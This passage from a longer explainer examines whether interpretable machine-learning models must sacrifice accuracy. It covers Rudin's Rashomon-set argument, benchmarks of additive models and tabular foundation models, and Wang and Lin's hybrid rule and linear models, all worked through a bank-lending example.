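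Rudin also objects that such charts assume a fixed dataset. She worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid from inspection records, free-text trouble tickets and accounts of cables going back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. The large gains came from reading the models, finding problems in the data and reprocessing it. The most accurate predictors the team found were sparse models. In a project like this, interpretability raises accuracy, and a benchmark that tests every algorithm on the same finished dataset can't measure that effect.

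Her best-known example is a rule list for predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years:

```
if age 18-20 and male                     -> arrest
else if age 21-23 and 2-3 prior offences  -> arrest
else if more than 3 prior offences        -> arrest
else                                      -> no arrest
```

An algorithm called CORELS, which Rudin helped to develop, found this list in data from Broward County, Florida. The list's true and false positive rates there are similar to those of COMPAS, which uses far more information. This reflects poorly on COMPAS, but it is limited evidence about whether interpretability reduces accuracy, because COMPAS also seems to be a fairly simple model. Rudin says that experts designed it by hand, and that its documentation suggests it would be interpretable if its owner published it. The studies she cites in which standard machine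 learning tools predict rearrest no better than interpretable models are more direct evidence.

In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition that required entrants to build a black box for predicting loan default and then explain it. According to Rudin, interpretable models did just as well as black boxes on FICO's data, and a team that included her won one of the prizes with an additive model.

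### The Rashomon-set argument

A handful of examples could be luck, but Rudin gives a general reason to expect more of them. Many different models often predict about equally well on a finite dataset, so the data cannot separate them. If this set of models is large and varied, it probably includes one that people can read. The argument does not assume that the world is simple.

The group of near-ties is the *Rashomon set*, named after Akira Kurosawa's film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. For a class of models F and a tolerance θ (theta), the definition is

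R(F, θ) = all f in F with training error ≤ (lowest training error in F) + θ

If the bank's best model gets 18% of cases wrong and θ is two percentage points, every model in the class with an error rate of 20% or less belongs to the set. The *Rashomon ratio* is the share of the class that belongs to the set. If 1,000 models out of 100,000 qualify, the ratio is 1%.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, turned the argument into theorems about a simple class that sits inside a complex one. The first theorem assumes that at least one simple model is within γ (gamma) of the best complex model, measured on the whole population and not just the training data. Then, with probability at least 1 − ε,

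lowest training error among simple models ≤ L* + γ + b √( ln(1/ε) / 2n )

Here L* is the lowest error any complex model achieves on the population, b is the largest possible loss on one case, and n is the number of training cases. For the bank, n is 1,000 and b is 1. With ε at 0.05, the square-root term is 0.039, so if γ is 0.02, the best simple model's training error is at most 5.9 points above L*. This guarantee is loose, but with 100,000 applications the square-root term would shrink to 0.004.

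The theorem assumes that a good simple model exists, which is what the bank wants to find out. To address this, Semenova and colleagues imagine drawing the simple models at random from a complex class of 100,000 models. The more near-best models the class contains, the fewer simple models are needed for the guarantee to hold with at least 99% probability.

| Near-best models in the complex class | Simple models needed |
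|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5,156 |
| 1% | 526 |
| 5% | 104 |

The paper acknowledges that real rule lists are not drawn at random from the larger class, so they might all be far from every good model in it. Another theorem therefore replaces the random draw with two conditions. Every near-best complex model must have a simple model close to it, and the loss must be smooth, meaning that models with similar outputs have similar losses. If both hold, a large Rashomon set contains several simple models. The number of wrong decisions is not a smooth loss, because a tiny change in an applicant's score can turn an approval into a refusal.

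Semenova and colleagues say that analysts can check the closeness condition for some model classes, but that most of the conditions are not simple to verify. Nobody can compute the Rashomon set for a whole population, because that would require outcomes for people who have not applied yet.

A function that counts as simple in the theorems may also be too complicated for someone at a bank to read. One of the approximation results the paper lists covers functions that take only N different values. Ten values are enough to match any score between 0 and 1 to within 0.05. But the groups of applicants who share each value can be complicated, and describing who belongs to each group could take as many pages as describing the ensemble.

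The argument is more useful for deciding when a search is worth the effort. If boosted trees, a neural network and a support vector machine all reach about the same accuracy on the bank's data, the Rashomon set may be large, which gives the analysts a reason to look for a readable model in it. Running several standard methods takes much less work than searching for an optimal rule list. Semenova and colleagues also tried model classes of increasing size on 52 public datasets. On every dataset, error first fell as the class grew and then levelled off, while the share of near-best models shrank. They suggest stopping at the size where error levels off.

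Noise seems to explain much of the pattern. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) shows that noisier data lead to larger Rashomon ratios through the way practitioners train models. Whether someone repays a loan depends partly on illnesses and job losses that no application form records, so no model can predict repayment almost perfectly, and many models do about equally well. If this explanation is right, interpretable models should be about as accurate as black boxes in lending and criminal justice, and less accurate where the inputs nearly determine the answer.

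### Additive models against black boxes

An older study by the statistician David Hand, cited by Molnar and colleagues, found that simple models often achieve more than 90% of the predictive power of much more complex ones on a well-known collection of datasets. How much the remaining 10% matters depends on the task. Suppose always predicting the most common outcome is wrong for 30% of applicants and the ensemble is wrong for 18%. If predictive power means improvement over that baseline, a simple model with 90% of the ensemble's predictive power would be wrong for 19.2%.

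More complexity does not reliably help among black boxes either. *When Trees Outdo Neural Networks* describes tests on tables with 10,000 or 50,000 training examples, where the best tree-based models did 20 to 30 percent better than the best deep networks. Irrelevant columns especially hurt one type of network. But the winning models were ensembles of trees, which are also hard for people to read, so the result is evidence against needless complexity rather than for interpretable models.

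The readable models that compete most seriously with ensembles are generalized additive models, which add up one curve per input. Microsoft Research's version, the explainable boosting machine (EBM), learns its curves by boosting, the technique behind the strongest tree ensembles, and also detects pairs of inputs that matter jointly. Its developers claim, in a project description copied on Ecosyste.ms, that EBMs are as accurate as random forests and boosted trees. Their figures for a dataset on income also show ordinary logistic regression slightly ahead of a random forest, with an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.907 against 0.903. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

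Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) ran a larger test in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, comparing seven kinds of additive model with seven commonly used machine learning models on 20 tabular datasets. They tuned every model's settings extensively and used cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the data for testing. This took 68,500 runs, or about 245 per model per dataset. They concluded that there is no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability for tabular data.

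The study was meant to correct the belief that only black boxes can be highly accurate. Its finding of no strict trade-off means that additive models sometimes match black boxes, so a bank could accept the conclusion and still find that an ensemble does better on its own applications. The finding is also not quite independent confirmation of earlier work. A previous study, summarized by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, compared five additive models with six traditional ones and also found no strict trade-off, but all five of its authors worked on the larger study too.

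*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 real-world tabular datasets. For predicting numbers, EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a compact formula, performed best, and a dataset's characteristics were enough to infer the ranking. For predicting categories, the ranking was much less predictable. Comparing a black box with only one interpretable model therefore risks underestimating how accurate interpretable models can be.

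Additive models have a known blind spot, which a small example shows. Suppose a bank lends in euros or dollars to people who earn euros or dollars, and borrowers repay if the two currencies match. An additive model gives points a for the currency of the salary and b for the currency of the loan. The two matching cases together score

[a(€) + b(€)] + [a($) + b($)]

and the two mismatched cases together score

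[a(€) + b($)] + [a($) + b(€)]

These sums are equal whatever the points are, so the model can't place both matching cases above both mismatched ones. An EBM can, because it can include a term for the pair of inputs. It would still miss a pattern that depended on three inputs together. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) says that additive models lose performance on datasets dominated by high-order interactions, though they remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly small datasets.

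Some studies find a trade-off. Obster scored algorithms for interpretability, tested them on bicycle traffic in four cities, and found that the more interpretable ones tended to predict less well. This supports the claim that complex models *usually* predict better, but only for one kind of data. A correlation across algorithms also doesn't show how far the best interpretable model fell behind, and one interpretable model could still have been among the most accurate.

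### Tabular foundation models

Rudin compared readable models with the black boxes of 2018, and newer black boxes are harder to match. With a tabular foundation model, the bank supplies past applications and their outcomes along with a new application, and gets a prediction without training its own model.

AIMultiple, an industry analyst, compared several of these models with boosted trees and logistic regression. The table shows average AUC. "Mixed" datasets contain both numbers and categories.

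| Size and type of data | Foundation models | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 rows, numeric | 93.7% | 91.2% (logistic regression) |
| 1,001 to 10,000 rows, mixed | 85.5% | 83.4% (CatBoost) |
| Over 10,000 rows, numeric | 99.6% | 97.0% (XGBoost) |
| Over 10,000 rows, mixed | 89.2% | 87.6% (LightGBM) |

CatBoost, XGBoost and LightGBM are all packages for boosted trees. They trail by about two points, which is not huge, but until recently analysts expected boosted trees to catch up on large tables, and in this comparison they did not. The 2.6-point gap on large numeric tables deserves little weight because that group contains only one dataset with a yes-or-no outcome. Logistic regression stayed close on small numeric tables but fell to 77.5% on small mixed ones. That fall may come partly from how the testers turned categories into numbers, which matters a great deal for a linear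 model.

If EBMs match boosted trees, as their developers say, and foundation models lead boosted trees by about two points, then EBMs should trail foundation models by about two points. This indirect estimate is only a guess, because the two comparisons used different data and settings.

In the *Mindful Modeler* post *When trees still beat tabular foundation models*, Molnar calls himself "rather optimistic" about the new models but adds that they don't always win. On TabBench V2, a benchmark of 189 classification tasks with 100 to 150,000 rows each, boosted trees still win on datasets with certain characteristics, and tuned neural networks win on a small cluster. In all of the datasets, every row comes independently from the same source. Loan applications in a recession don't come from the same source as those in the preceding boom, so a lender should be careful about relying on the rankings.

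A stronger black box also changes the Rashomon argument. Rudin suggests using the accuracy of boosted trees as the baseline for near-ties. Suppose boosted trees get 18% of cases wrong and a rule list gets 19.5% wrong. With a tolerance of two points, the cutoff is 20% and the rule list is a near-tie. If a foundation model gets the error down to 16%, the cutoff falls to 18% and the same rule list no longer qualifies. A tie found in 2018 may therefore no longer hold, though a better black box can gain little where noise already limits accuracy.

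### Images and text

All the evidence so far comes from tables, whose columns people chose because they meant something. A photograph is a grid of pixels, and no single pixel means anything by itself. If a bird moves slightly to the left, nearly every pixel value changes, but the species stays the same. Rudin agrees that deep learning brings major gains here, and that the choice of algorithm affects performance on raw data such as pixels or sound files. A short rule list over pixels would be hopeless, and she says sparsity in pixels does not make sense as a goal.

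She answers by changing what counts as interpretable. She describes a neural network with an extra layer that stores parts of training images as prototypes, such as the typical head of a blue jay. The network compares parts of a new picture with the prototypes, weights the similarities and adds them up to choose a species. These networks have been about as accurate as the black boxes researchers derived them from. Because the network actually uses these comparisons to choose, they explain its choice faithfully, which post-hoc explanations do not. But a neural network still has to learn what makes two patches of feathers similar, and people cannot follow how it measures that similarity, although they can see which prototypes counted. The result therefore supports a weaker claim than the one about tables.

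Test accuracy on images can also overstate how well a model works. Rudin cites a network for reading chest X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which indicated the type of equipment and not the patient's condition. Such a network may do well on test images from the same hospitals and much worse on images from new machines.

Text lies somewhere in between. The trouble tickets in the New York project were free text, which analysts can turn into columns, for instance by recording whether a ticket mentions smoke. If the columns capture what matters, a readable model can compete with a black box as it would on any other table. Nobody has an adequate list of columns for translating a paragraph or answering an open question, so the argument that readable models can match black boxes on tables gives no reason to expect the same for these tasks.

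### What counts as interpretable

Whether there is a trade-off also depends on which models count as interpretable. *Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning* (Zschech, Weinzierl and Kraus, 2026) collects competing definitions from the literature. One concerns understanding a model as a whole, while another depends on who is reading it.

So Kruschel and colleagues' result depends on accepting additive models as interpretable. Under Molnar's strict standard, which allows only very short trees and very sparse regressions, the most accurate interpretable models in the comparison would no longer qualify. A stricter definition leaves a smaller class of models, and by the inequality about training error, a smaller class can never fit the training data better than the larger class that contains it.

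The curves may be less informative than they look. John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, warns that different sets of curves can produce identical predictions. If the bank's files contained each applicant's age in both years and days, a model could put the whole effect of age on either column, or split it between them, without changing any applicant's score. An officer reading the charts might conclude that one of the columns was irrelevant. Real inputs rarely duplicate each other so exactly, but income and debts overlap enough to cause a milder form of the problem. John argues for restraint in calling such models interpretable or suitable for safety-critical uses.

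One response is to measure interpretability directly. Schneider, Bischl and Thomas count how many inputs a model uses, how many interactions it has between inputs, and how many inputs have effects that change direction, such as a risk that falls with age and later rises. Their software searches for models that do well on accuracy and all three counts together. It returns a range of models, which they found could compete with XGBoost and EBMs. An analyst can use this range to see how much accuracy one more interaction adds on the data at hand. However, the counts don't measure how well a reader understands the model.

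OVGU's *Research paper published in IJIM*, a notice from the university in Magdeburg, reports a user study by researchers there and in Würzburg. The study found three groups of algorithms with somewhat distinct performance, whereas DARPA's chart shows a smooth curve. It also found that end users did not necessarily find a mathematically interpretable model explainable. A bank could therefore give up accuracy for a model its officers still cannot follow.

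### Tuning and the cost of the search

Most learning algorithms have settings that an analyst must choose, such as the number of trees in a random forest. Rudin says that changing one algorithm's settings can affect accuracy more than switching to another algorithm. She also thinks publication culture exaggerates the differences between algorithms. Reviewers often reject papers that report little or no gain, so researchers have an incentive to tune their own method carefully, tune competing methods badly, and leave out datasets on which their own does poorly.

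The same temptation exists for people who promote interpretable models. *InterpretML* (2019), the paper on the software that contains the EBM, compared all models at their default settings, although it recommends other settings for the EBM when accuracy and interpretability matter most. Such a comparison can be unfair because one model's defaults may be much closer to its best settings than another's. Suppose an additive model scores 80% at its defaults and 82% after tuning, while an ensemble scores 81.5% and 82%. The default comparison shows a gap of 1.5 points that a day of tuning would remove. The long search by Kruschel and colleagues therefore makes their comparison more convincing than most.

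Readable models can also take longer to train. Billa and colleagues report an "interpretability tax", meaning that methods that explicitly optimise for sparse structure take significantly longer. This is because finding the best short rule list is a hard search problem, whereas an ensemble only has to keep adding trees. Clever algorithms shorten the search. CORELS, for example, solved the Broward County problem in under a minute. Rudin accepts that readable models also take expertise that many organisations lack, but she argues that in high-stakes decisions this effort costs less than a flawed model would. Part of the apparent trade-off with accuracy may therefore be a trade-off with time and skill.

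### When does a small gain matter?

Suppose the bank's tests put the ensemble at 82% accuracy and a rule list at 81%. With 1,000 test cases, an accuracy of 82% has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so the difference could be due to chance. If it is real, the ensemble gets ten more applications right in every 1,000. If those ten are defaults that would each have cost the bank 5,000 dollars, the ensemble saves 50,000. If they are good customers worth 500 dollars each whom the rules would have refused, it gains 5,000, even though the accuracy figures are the same. In sepsis prediction, ten more correct predictions might mean ten patients treated in time, and few hospitals would give that up for a readable score if they trusted the accuracy test.

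The philosophers Grote and Buchholz argue that the trade-off entangles ethical and epistemological questions. We can use a benchmark to estimate how many more people a black box would classify correctly, but somebody still has to decide how much weight to give a refused applicant's right to a reason.

Rudin considers two rules that would force organisations to face this choice. The stricter one would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. Its effect would depend heavily on how "equally" is defined, because a vendor could cite half a point of extra accuracy to keep using a black box. The weaker rule would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Organisations could still choose the black box, but they would have to measure the trade-off instead of assuming it.

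As with fidelity, overall accuracy can hide a difference between groups. If the ensemble is five percentage points more accurate for the 200 self-employed applicants and no more accurate for the 800 salaried ones, its overall lead is one point. A bank that looked only at overall accuracy might give up readable decisions for all 1,000 applicants to get better predictions for 200 of them.

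## How do rules or a linear model decide which cases to keep?

To build a hybrid model, the bank has to find the applicants for whom rules do about as well as the ensemble. These applicants rarely form a group that anyone could name in advance. In *Hybrid Predictive Models* (2021), the journal version of their 2019 preprint, Wang and Lin use the training algorithm to find them. The bank specifies how much extra error it would accept for more readable decisions, and the algorithm uses that preference to look for the rules or linear model with the best trade-off between error and readability.

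### Positive rules, negative rules, black box

In a hybrid rule set, the program checks the positive rules, which here predict default, before the negative rules:

```
if missed payments in the past year >= 4
   or (debts >= 60% of income and job held < 1 year)     -> refuse
else if debts < 20% of income and job held >= 5 years    -> approve
else                                                     -> black box
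```

The order of the groups affects the label, but the order of the rules within a group does not, because those rules all give the same label. An applicant with four missed payments, low debts and a steady job meets a rule in each group, and the bank refuses the loan because the positive rules come first.

The rules can also return probabilities. Each rule then gives the share of its training cases that were positive, and if several rules in a group apply, the program uses the one that covers the most cases. In Wang and Lin's model for predicting heart disease over ten years, one positive rule covers patients who have diabetes and meet three other conditions. Its probability is only 29%, but that is more than three times the average of 8.5%.

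### The price of a readable decision

Training looks for the rules with the lowest value of

objective = error rate + α₁ × number of conditions − α₂ × transparency

The error rate counts the whole system's mistakes on the training data, whichever component made them. The bank chooses the penalty α₁ and the reward α₂. Wang's original objective counted rules instead of conditions, so a rule with four conditions received the same penalty as a rule with one.

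Suppose the black box makes 135 errors on 1,000 past applications. The rules above have five conditions and cover 600 of those applications. They get 48 of the 600 wrong, and the black box gets 45 of the same 600 wrong. The penalty is 0.001 and the reward is 0.05.

| | Black box alone | Rules and black box |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on the 600 covered cases | 45 | 48 |
| Errors on the other 400 cases | 90 | 90 |
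| Error rate | 0.135 | 0.138 |
| Penalty for conditions | 0 | + 0.005 |
| Reward for transparency | 0 | − 0.030 |
| Objective | 0.135 | 0.113 |

The rules cause three more errors, but the objective falls from 0.135 to 0.113, so the algorithm prefers them to the black box alone.

The rules are worth using only if the reward α₂ is at least about 0.013. They add 0.003 in errors and 0.005 in conditions, so 0.6 × α₂ must be at least 0.008. Looking only at the 600 covered cases gives the same threshold. The rules are wrong on 8% of them and the black box on 7.5%, a difference of 0.5 percentage points. The penalty for the five conditions, spread over those 600 cases, adds 0.83 points, for a total of 1.33 points, or about 0.013.

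A reward of 0.05 means the bank would accept one extra error for every 20 additional readable decisions. The bank can't determine from any dataset whether this trade-off is worthwhile. The objective also counts all errors equally, although a default can cost the bank far more than wrongly refusing a customer.

The algorithm evaluates further rules in the same way. Suppose another rule has two conditions, covers 40 of the remaining applications and adds two errors. Its conditions and errors add 0.004 to the objective and its coverage subtracts 0.002, so the objective rises to 0.115 and the rule is not worth adding. If it covered 100 applications with the same two extra errors, its coverage would subtract 0.005 and the objective would fall to 0.112.

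If the reward is very large, the rules handle every case and the black box is never used, while a very large penalty makes the best rule set empty.

### How the algorithm searches for rules

An off-the-shelf program called FP-growth first lists candidate rules, which are combinations of conditions that occur often in the training data. Even 300 candidates can form 2³⁰⁰ different sets, far too many to try, so the algorithm uses simulated annealing, a search that moves from one set to a slightly different one.

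It starts with no rules at all. At each step it makes one of three changes, with roughly equal probability:

- It removes a rule, to make the set simpler.
- It adds a rule, to raise transparency.
- It picks a case that the system currently gets wrong and tries to correct it.

The correction depends on where the error came from. If a refusal rule matched an applicant who repaid, the algorithm removes that rule. If an approval rule matched an applicant who defaulted, the algorithm removes that rule or adds a refusal rule, which takes precedence over it. If the black box made the error, the algorithm cannot change it, so it adds a rule that gives the applicant the right label. When several rules would work, the algorithm sometimes picks the most precise one and sometimes a random one.

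The algorithm keeps any change that lowers the objective. It also keeps some changes that raise it, with probability

exp(−increase / temperature)

The temperature falls during the search. A change that raises the objective by 0.002 has an 82% chance of acceptance at a temperature of 0.01, but only a 14% chance at 0.001. Early in the search, the algorithm can therefore leave a set that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. It returns the best set it found, which may not be the best that exists. Another run can return different rules.

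Wang and Lin shorten the search with several bounds. No system can have an error rate below 0 or a transparency above 1, so a set with k conditions has an objective of at least α₁k − α₂. Once the search has found a set with an objective of 0.113, the best set can have at most (0.113 + 0.05) / 0.001 = 163 conditions, which excludes very little. If the penalty per condition were 0.01, the rules above would no longer improve on the black box alone, and the black box's objective of 0.135 would limit the best set to 18 conditions.

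Another bound removes candidate positive rules before the search starts if they cover fewer than α₁ × N of the N training cases, where α₁ is the penalty per condition. The rationale is that dropping such a rule reduces the penalty by more than it can increase the error. This overlooks the reward for transparency. With a penalty of 0.01 and a reward of 0.5, both within the ranges Wang and Lin tried, the bound discards positive rules that cover fewer than 10 of 1,000 cases. But a one-condition rule that covered only eight cases and corrected the black box's error on each would change the objective by −0.008 + 0.01 − 0.004 = −0.002, so it would be worth keeping. The mistake probably matters little in practice, since a bank has few reasons to want such narrow rules.

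### A linear model with two thresholds

Rules need no separate gate, but a linear model gives every applicant a score, so it needs another way to pass cases on. Wang and Lin use two thresholds, θ₊ and θ₋:

- score ≥ θ₊: approve
- score ≤ θ₋: refuse
- score in between: black box

If the bank's points card has thresholds of 60 and 40, it approves an applicant with 62 points, rejects one with 35, and passes one with 47 to the black box.

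Training sets the coefficients and the thresholds together by minimising

average loss + α₁ × size of coefficients + α₂ × (θ₊ − θ₋)

The loss depends on what the black box predicts. Suppose the applicant with 47 points repays. If the black box would approve, the system approves any score above 40, so the applicant's margin is 7. If the black box would refuse, the system approves only scores of 60 or more, so the margin is −13. The logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−margin)), is almost 0 in the first case and about 13 in the second. Training therefore concentrates on applicants the black box gets wrong. For the others, it mostly needs to avoid overturning a correct decision.

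Each margin is a weighted sum of the quantities that training adjusts, and the loss is a convex function of the margin. This makes the objective convex, or bowl-shaped, so a search that can no longer improve by small steps has reached the lowest point. Rule sets have no such guarantee. The linear models also trained faster, with average times on four datasets ranging from 26 seconds to two and a half minutes, compared with two to 42 minutes for the rule sets.

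The guarantee applies only to this objective, which is an imperfect substitute for what the bank wants. It uses the loss in place of the number of errors and the width of the band in place of transparency. A narrow band from 45 to 55 could contain 400 applicants if many people score near 50, while a wider band from 20 to 40 might contain 100. Halving every coefficient and both thresholds also halves the width without changing any decision, although the loss changes. The bank therefore can't calculate which α₂ would produce a transparency of 0.6. It has to train models with different values of α₂ and count the applicants in each band. Wang and Lin tried values from −0.1 to 0.1, and the negative ones reward a wide band.

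### The reject option

The band resembles an older idea, the reject option, which lets a classifier decline to decide doubtful cases. The classical analysis is C. K. Chow's 1970 paper on the trade-off between errors and rejections. Suppose an error has a penalty of 1, a rejection has a penalty of d, and the classifier knows the true probabilities. It should reject a case whenever its chance of being wrong is greater than d. If d is 0.2, it should decline to decide on every applicant whose chance of repaying is between 0.2 and 0.8. Approving an applicant with a 0.7 chance has an expected penalty of 0.3, which is more than the 0.2 for declining to decide.

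In this analysis the cost of a rejection is fixed. It could be the time of a clerk who reads the file. In a hybrid model, the rejected case goes to a black box that can also be wrong, so the cost varies from case to case. Leaving aside the penalty for conditions, the rule-set objective favours keeping a case if

chance that the rules are wrong ≤ chance that the black box is wrong + α₂

Uncertainty alone is a poor reason to pass an applicant to the black box. Suppose an applicant has a 0.5 chance of repaying because repayment depends on whether their employer closes, which no application form records. The black box will also be wrong half the time in such cases, so the bank would lose a readable reason for its decision without improving accuracy.

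Heile and colleagues tested a baseline close to the classical idea, a logistic regression that defers when its estimated probability is near 0.5. This baseline ignores whether the black box does any better on those cases. Wang and Lin's loss uses the black box's predictions, so training can place the thresholds where the black box helps. But the deferred cases must still fall in a single range of scores. If the black box is better for applicants with 45 to 50 points and for those with 70 to 75, no single range can defer both groups and keep the people in between. Rules can do this because the cases they defer don't have to be adjacent.

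### Linear models that compete for a case

Two thresholds suit a yes-or-no outcome. For three or more outcomes, Rafique, Wang and Lin (2019), in *Model-Agnostic Linear Competitors*, give each class its own linear model. Every model scores the case, and class k wins if

score of k − score of j ≥ θₖ for every other class j

If no class outscores the others by its required margin, the case goes to the black box. Suppose the bank predicts whether a borrower will pay on time, pay late or default, and "on time" needs a margin of 2. With scores of 9, 6 and 2, "on time" leads by 3, so the interpretable model predicts it. With scores of 7, 6 and 2, it leads by only 1, so the black box makes the prediction. With only two classes, the difference between their scores acts as a single score with a band around zero, much like the two-threshold model.

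The loss again depends on whether the black box classifies a case correctly. If it does, the system is also correct unless a wrong class wins. If it doesn't, the system is correct only when the correct class wins by its full margin. The objective also penalizes the sum of the margins, since smaller margins let the linear models handle more cases. The objective remains convex with this penalty.

Rafique and colleagues tested the method on Indian survey data about children under five, with five classes such as fever, respiratory infection and no illness. A random forest alone was 66.0% accurate. With the linear models in front of it, accuracy was 66.4% and transparency was 77.7%. The five linear models had 26 non-zero coefficients in total, while three decision trees with 46 to 84 rules were only 62% to 63% accurate. For one child, the linear models predicted respiratory infection largely because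 the child had first received animal or formula milk at 25 months, compared with an average of 4.3 months. This explains the prediction but is not evidence that introducing such milk late causes infections.

The researchers had also balanced the classes artificially because some illnesses were much rarer than others, so a clinic should not expect the same accuracy. On their other three datasets (coupons, forest cover and thyroid disease), accuracy fell as transparency rose.

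### What the black box has to supply

Like Wang's original version, all these methods need only the training cases, their true outcomes and the black box's predictions for them. For linear models, the black box's probabilities can replace its yes-or-no answers, and each case then counts partly towards each threshold. Wang and Lin suggest that the "black box" could be a person. A bank could train rules on an experienced officer's past decisions and their outcomes, then send the officer only the applications that the rules do not cover.

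The algorithm needs only the black box's predictions, but these can be misleadingly accurate on cases used to train the black box. Suppose an ensemble makes 20 errors on its 1,000 training cases but would make 135 on 1,000 new ones. The algorithm compares the rules' errors with those 20, so rules that are competitive on new applicants look much worse than the ensemble. Heile and colleagues warn that a hybrid model may then defer mainly where the black box has overfitted. The bank could reduce the problem by using, for each training case, a prediction from an ensemble trained without that case.

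### Accuracy against transparency

To see how transparency affects accuracy, Wang and Lin trained many models with different penalties and rewards and plotted each one's test accuracy against its transparency. Models that no other model beats on both measures form the *accuracy-transparency curve*, also known as a Pareto frontier. Where the curve is flat, the bank can make more of its decisions readable with almost no loss of accuracy.

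They used four datasets. With the census data, which cover 48,842 people, the models predict whether each person earns more than 50,000 dollars a year. With the juvenile data, from a survey of 4,023 young people about violence, they predict whether each will commit a delinquent act. The other two datasets concern coupons offered to drivers and whether New York police frisked people they had stopped. The table shows four of the models they describe in detail.

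| Data | Readable part | Transparency | Accuracy of whole system | Black box alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | Rules | 71.6% | 85.0% | 85.6% (AdaBoost) |
| Census | Linear model | 39.0% | 86.1% | 85.6% (AdaBoost) |
| Juvenile | Rules | 80.0% | 90.6% | 90.4% (XGBoost) |
| Juvenile | Linear model | 85.5% | 90.6% | 90.3% (AdaBoost) |

AdaBoost, like XGBoost, is a boosting method. The accuracy figures cover all test cases, including those the black box decided, so they don't measure accuracy on just the cases the rules decided.

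On the census data, the curve stays almost flat up to a transparency of about 50%. The model in the table has two rules, and both predict a low income. One applies to people with no capital gains or losses, limited education and certain occupations. The other applies to people aged 41 or under who have no capital gains, work under 40 hours a week and are not married to a civilian spouse. The black box therefore makes every high-income prediction. A bank whose rules all predicted the same outcome could explain many of the decisions with that outcome, but none with the opposite one.

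On the census data, the hybrid model was no more accurate than a fully readable model. A decision tree built with C4.5, a standard method, also reached 85.0%, with a transparency of 1. The hybrid model's advantage here is that its readable part is shorter. Its two rules have nine conditions in total, whereas the tree could have up to 30 leaves.

On the juvenile data, accuracy rises slightly until the readable part decides about 80% of cases and then drops quickly. The rise of 0.2 percentage points amounts to about two of the roughly 805 young people in the test set, which was one fifth of the data. The standard error of an accuracy near 90% on that many people is about one point. The result suggests that the rules did little harm, but the rise is too small to show that they helped. A linear model and an additive model without any black box scored 90.9% and 90.6%, though each used 303 terms,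 which Wang and Lin consider hardly interpretable.

On the other two datasets, accuracy fell steadily as transparency rose. For the coupons, the best black box was right 77.4% of the time and the best readable model 67.8%, a gap of 9.6 points. For the police stops the gap was only 1.6 points, 70.2% against 68.6%, but there was still no range where transparency rose without accuracy falling.

### How much transparency is free?

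Wang had earlier looked for the highest transparency that rules could reach without losing test accuracy. No model in this table has more than five rules.

| Data | With random forest | With AdaBoost | With XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juvenile delinquency | 82% | 61% | 78% |
| Credit card default | 91% | 89% | 90% |
| Repeat offending | 82% | 79% | 65% |
| Hospital readmission (diabetes) | 10% | 26% | 20% |

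Rules could handle about nine in ten credit card cases and between one and three in ten hospital readmission cases. These figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because they are the best results among many models measured on the test data. When analysts compare dozens of models on the same test cases, some will match the black box partly by luck. A bank should choose its model on one set of applications and measure its performance on another.

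Wang also tried to predict which medical crowdfunding appeals would fail. A neural network that used a week of daily activity was 96% accurate. A hybrid model whose seven rules used only facts known at launch had a transparency of 82% and an accuracy of 77%. With the rules, a family can learn a week earlier that its appeal may fail, but the hybrid model makes nearly six times as many errors.

Some of those rules are also strange. One predicts failure for any appeal launched before the 18th of a month, and another for any appeal launched in June. Either might reflect how the company collected its data rather than anything about fundraising. Because the rules are readable, someone can at least notice them and investigate.

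A hybrid model should also beat the best fully readable model that its users would accept. In the heart disease study, a linear model with 19 coefficients ranked patients better than some of the hybrid rule sets, without passing any patients to a black box. Wang and Lin conclude that those hybrids make sense only for users who find weighted sums too complicated and want rules they can check at a glance.

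### Newer tests

Two papers from 2026 tested hybrid rule sets again. In one, Heile and colleagues measured how many cases each method had to defer to come within two percentage points of XGBoost on every one of 25 datasets. All the earlier hybrid methods in the comparison had to defer most cases, as did the logistic regression that defers cases with predicted probabilities near 0.5. Heile and colleagues' own chain of trees had to defer about 40%. The flat curves on the census and juvenile data therefore look like favourable examples, though a method that must defer most cases on the hardest dataset may still keep many on the others.

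*When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* tests hybrid rule sets on three datasets and points out that users cannot set the transparency in advance, so the researchers had to try ten values of the reward, from 0.001 to 1, to cover the range of transparency. A bank that had promised readable reasons to at least 60% of its applicants would also have to try different values, then check that it still kept the promise for new applicants.

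## Which model should be trained first, and how many cases can it take?

Wang and Lin's methods start with a finished black box and then search for rules. Ferry and colleagues found the same order in every leading method for training hybrid models and named it *Post-Black-Box*. They proposed the reverse, *Pre-Black-Box*, in which analysts train the rules first and then fit a black box to the remaining cases. The order affects which component can make up for the other's weaknesses and how many cases the rules can take before the whole system becomes less accurate.

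### What each order allows

If the black box is trained first, its errors on the training data are known, and the search can look for rules that correct them. Suppose the bank's ensemble approved all 20 self-employed applicants with two missed payments, and 12 defaulted. A rule that refuses all 20 makes eight errors instead of 12, so the system becomes more accurate and 20 of its decisions become readable. This order also suits a bank that bought its black box from a vendor and cannot retrain it.

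If the rules come first, there are no black-box errors to correct yet. In return, the black box can specialise in the cases the rules leave to it. The bank could train it on those 400 applications alone, but a complex model overfits more easily on a small sample. Ferry and colleagues instead train it on all 1,000 applications and give case i the weight

wᵢ = e^(α·uᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(α·uⱼ)

Here uᵢ is 1 if the rules leave case i to the black box and 0 if they decide it. The sum in the denominator makes all the weights add up to 1. The *specialisation coefficient* α sets how much more the remaining cases count. At the bank, where the rules cover 600 applications, it would work like this:

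| α | Cost of an error on a remaining case, relative to a covered one | Share of total weight on the 400 remaining cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 40% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 64% |
| 2 | 7.39 | 83% |
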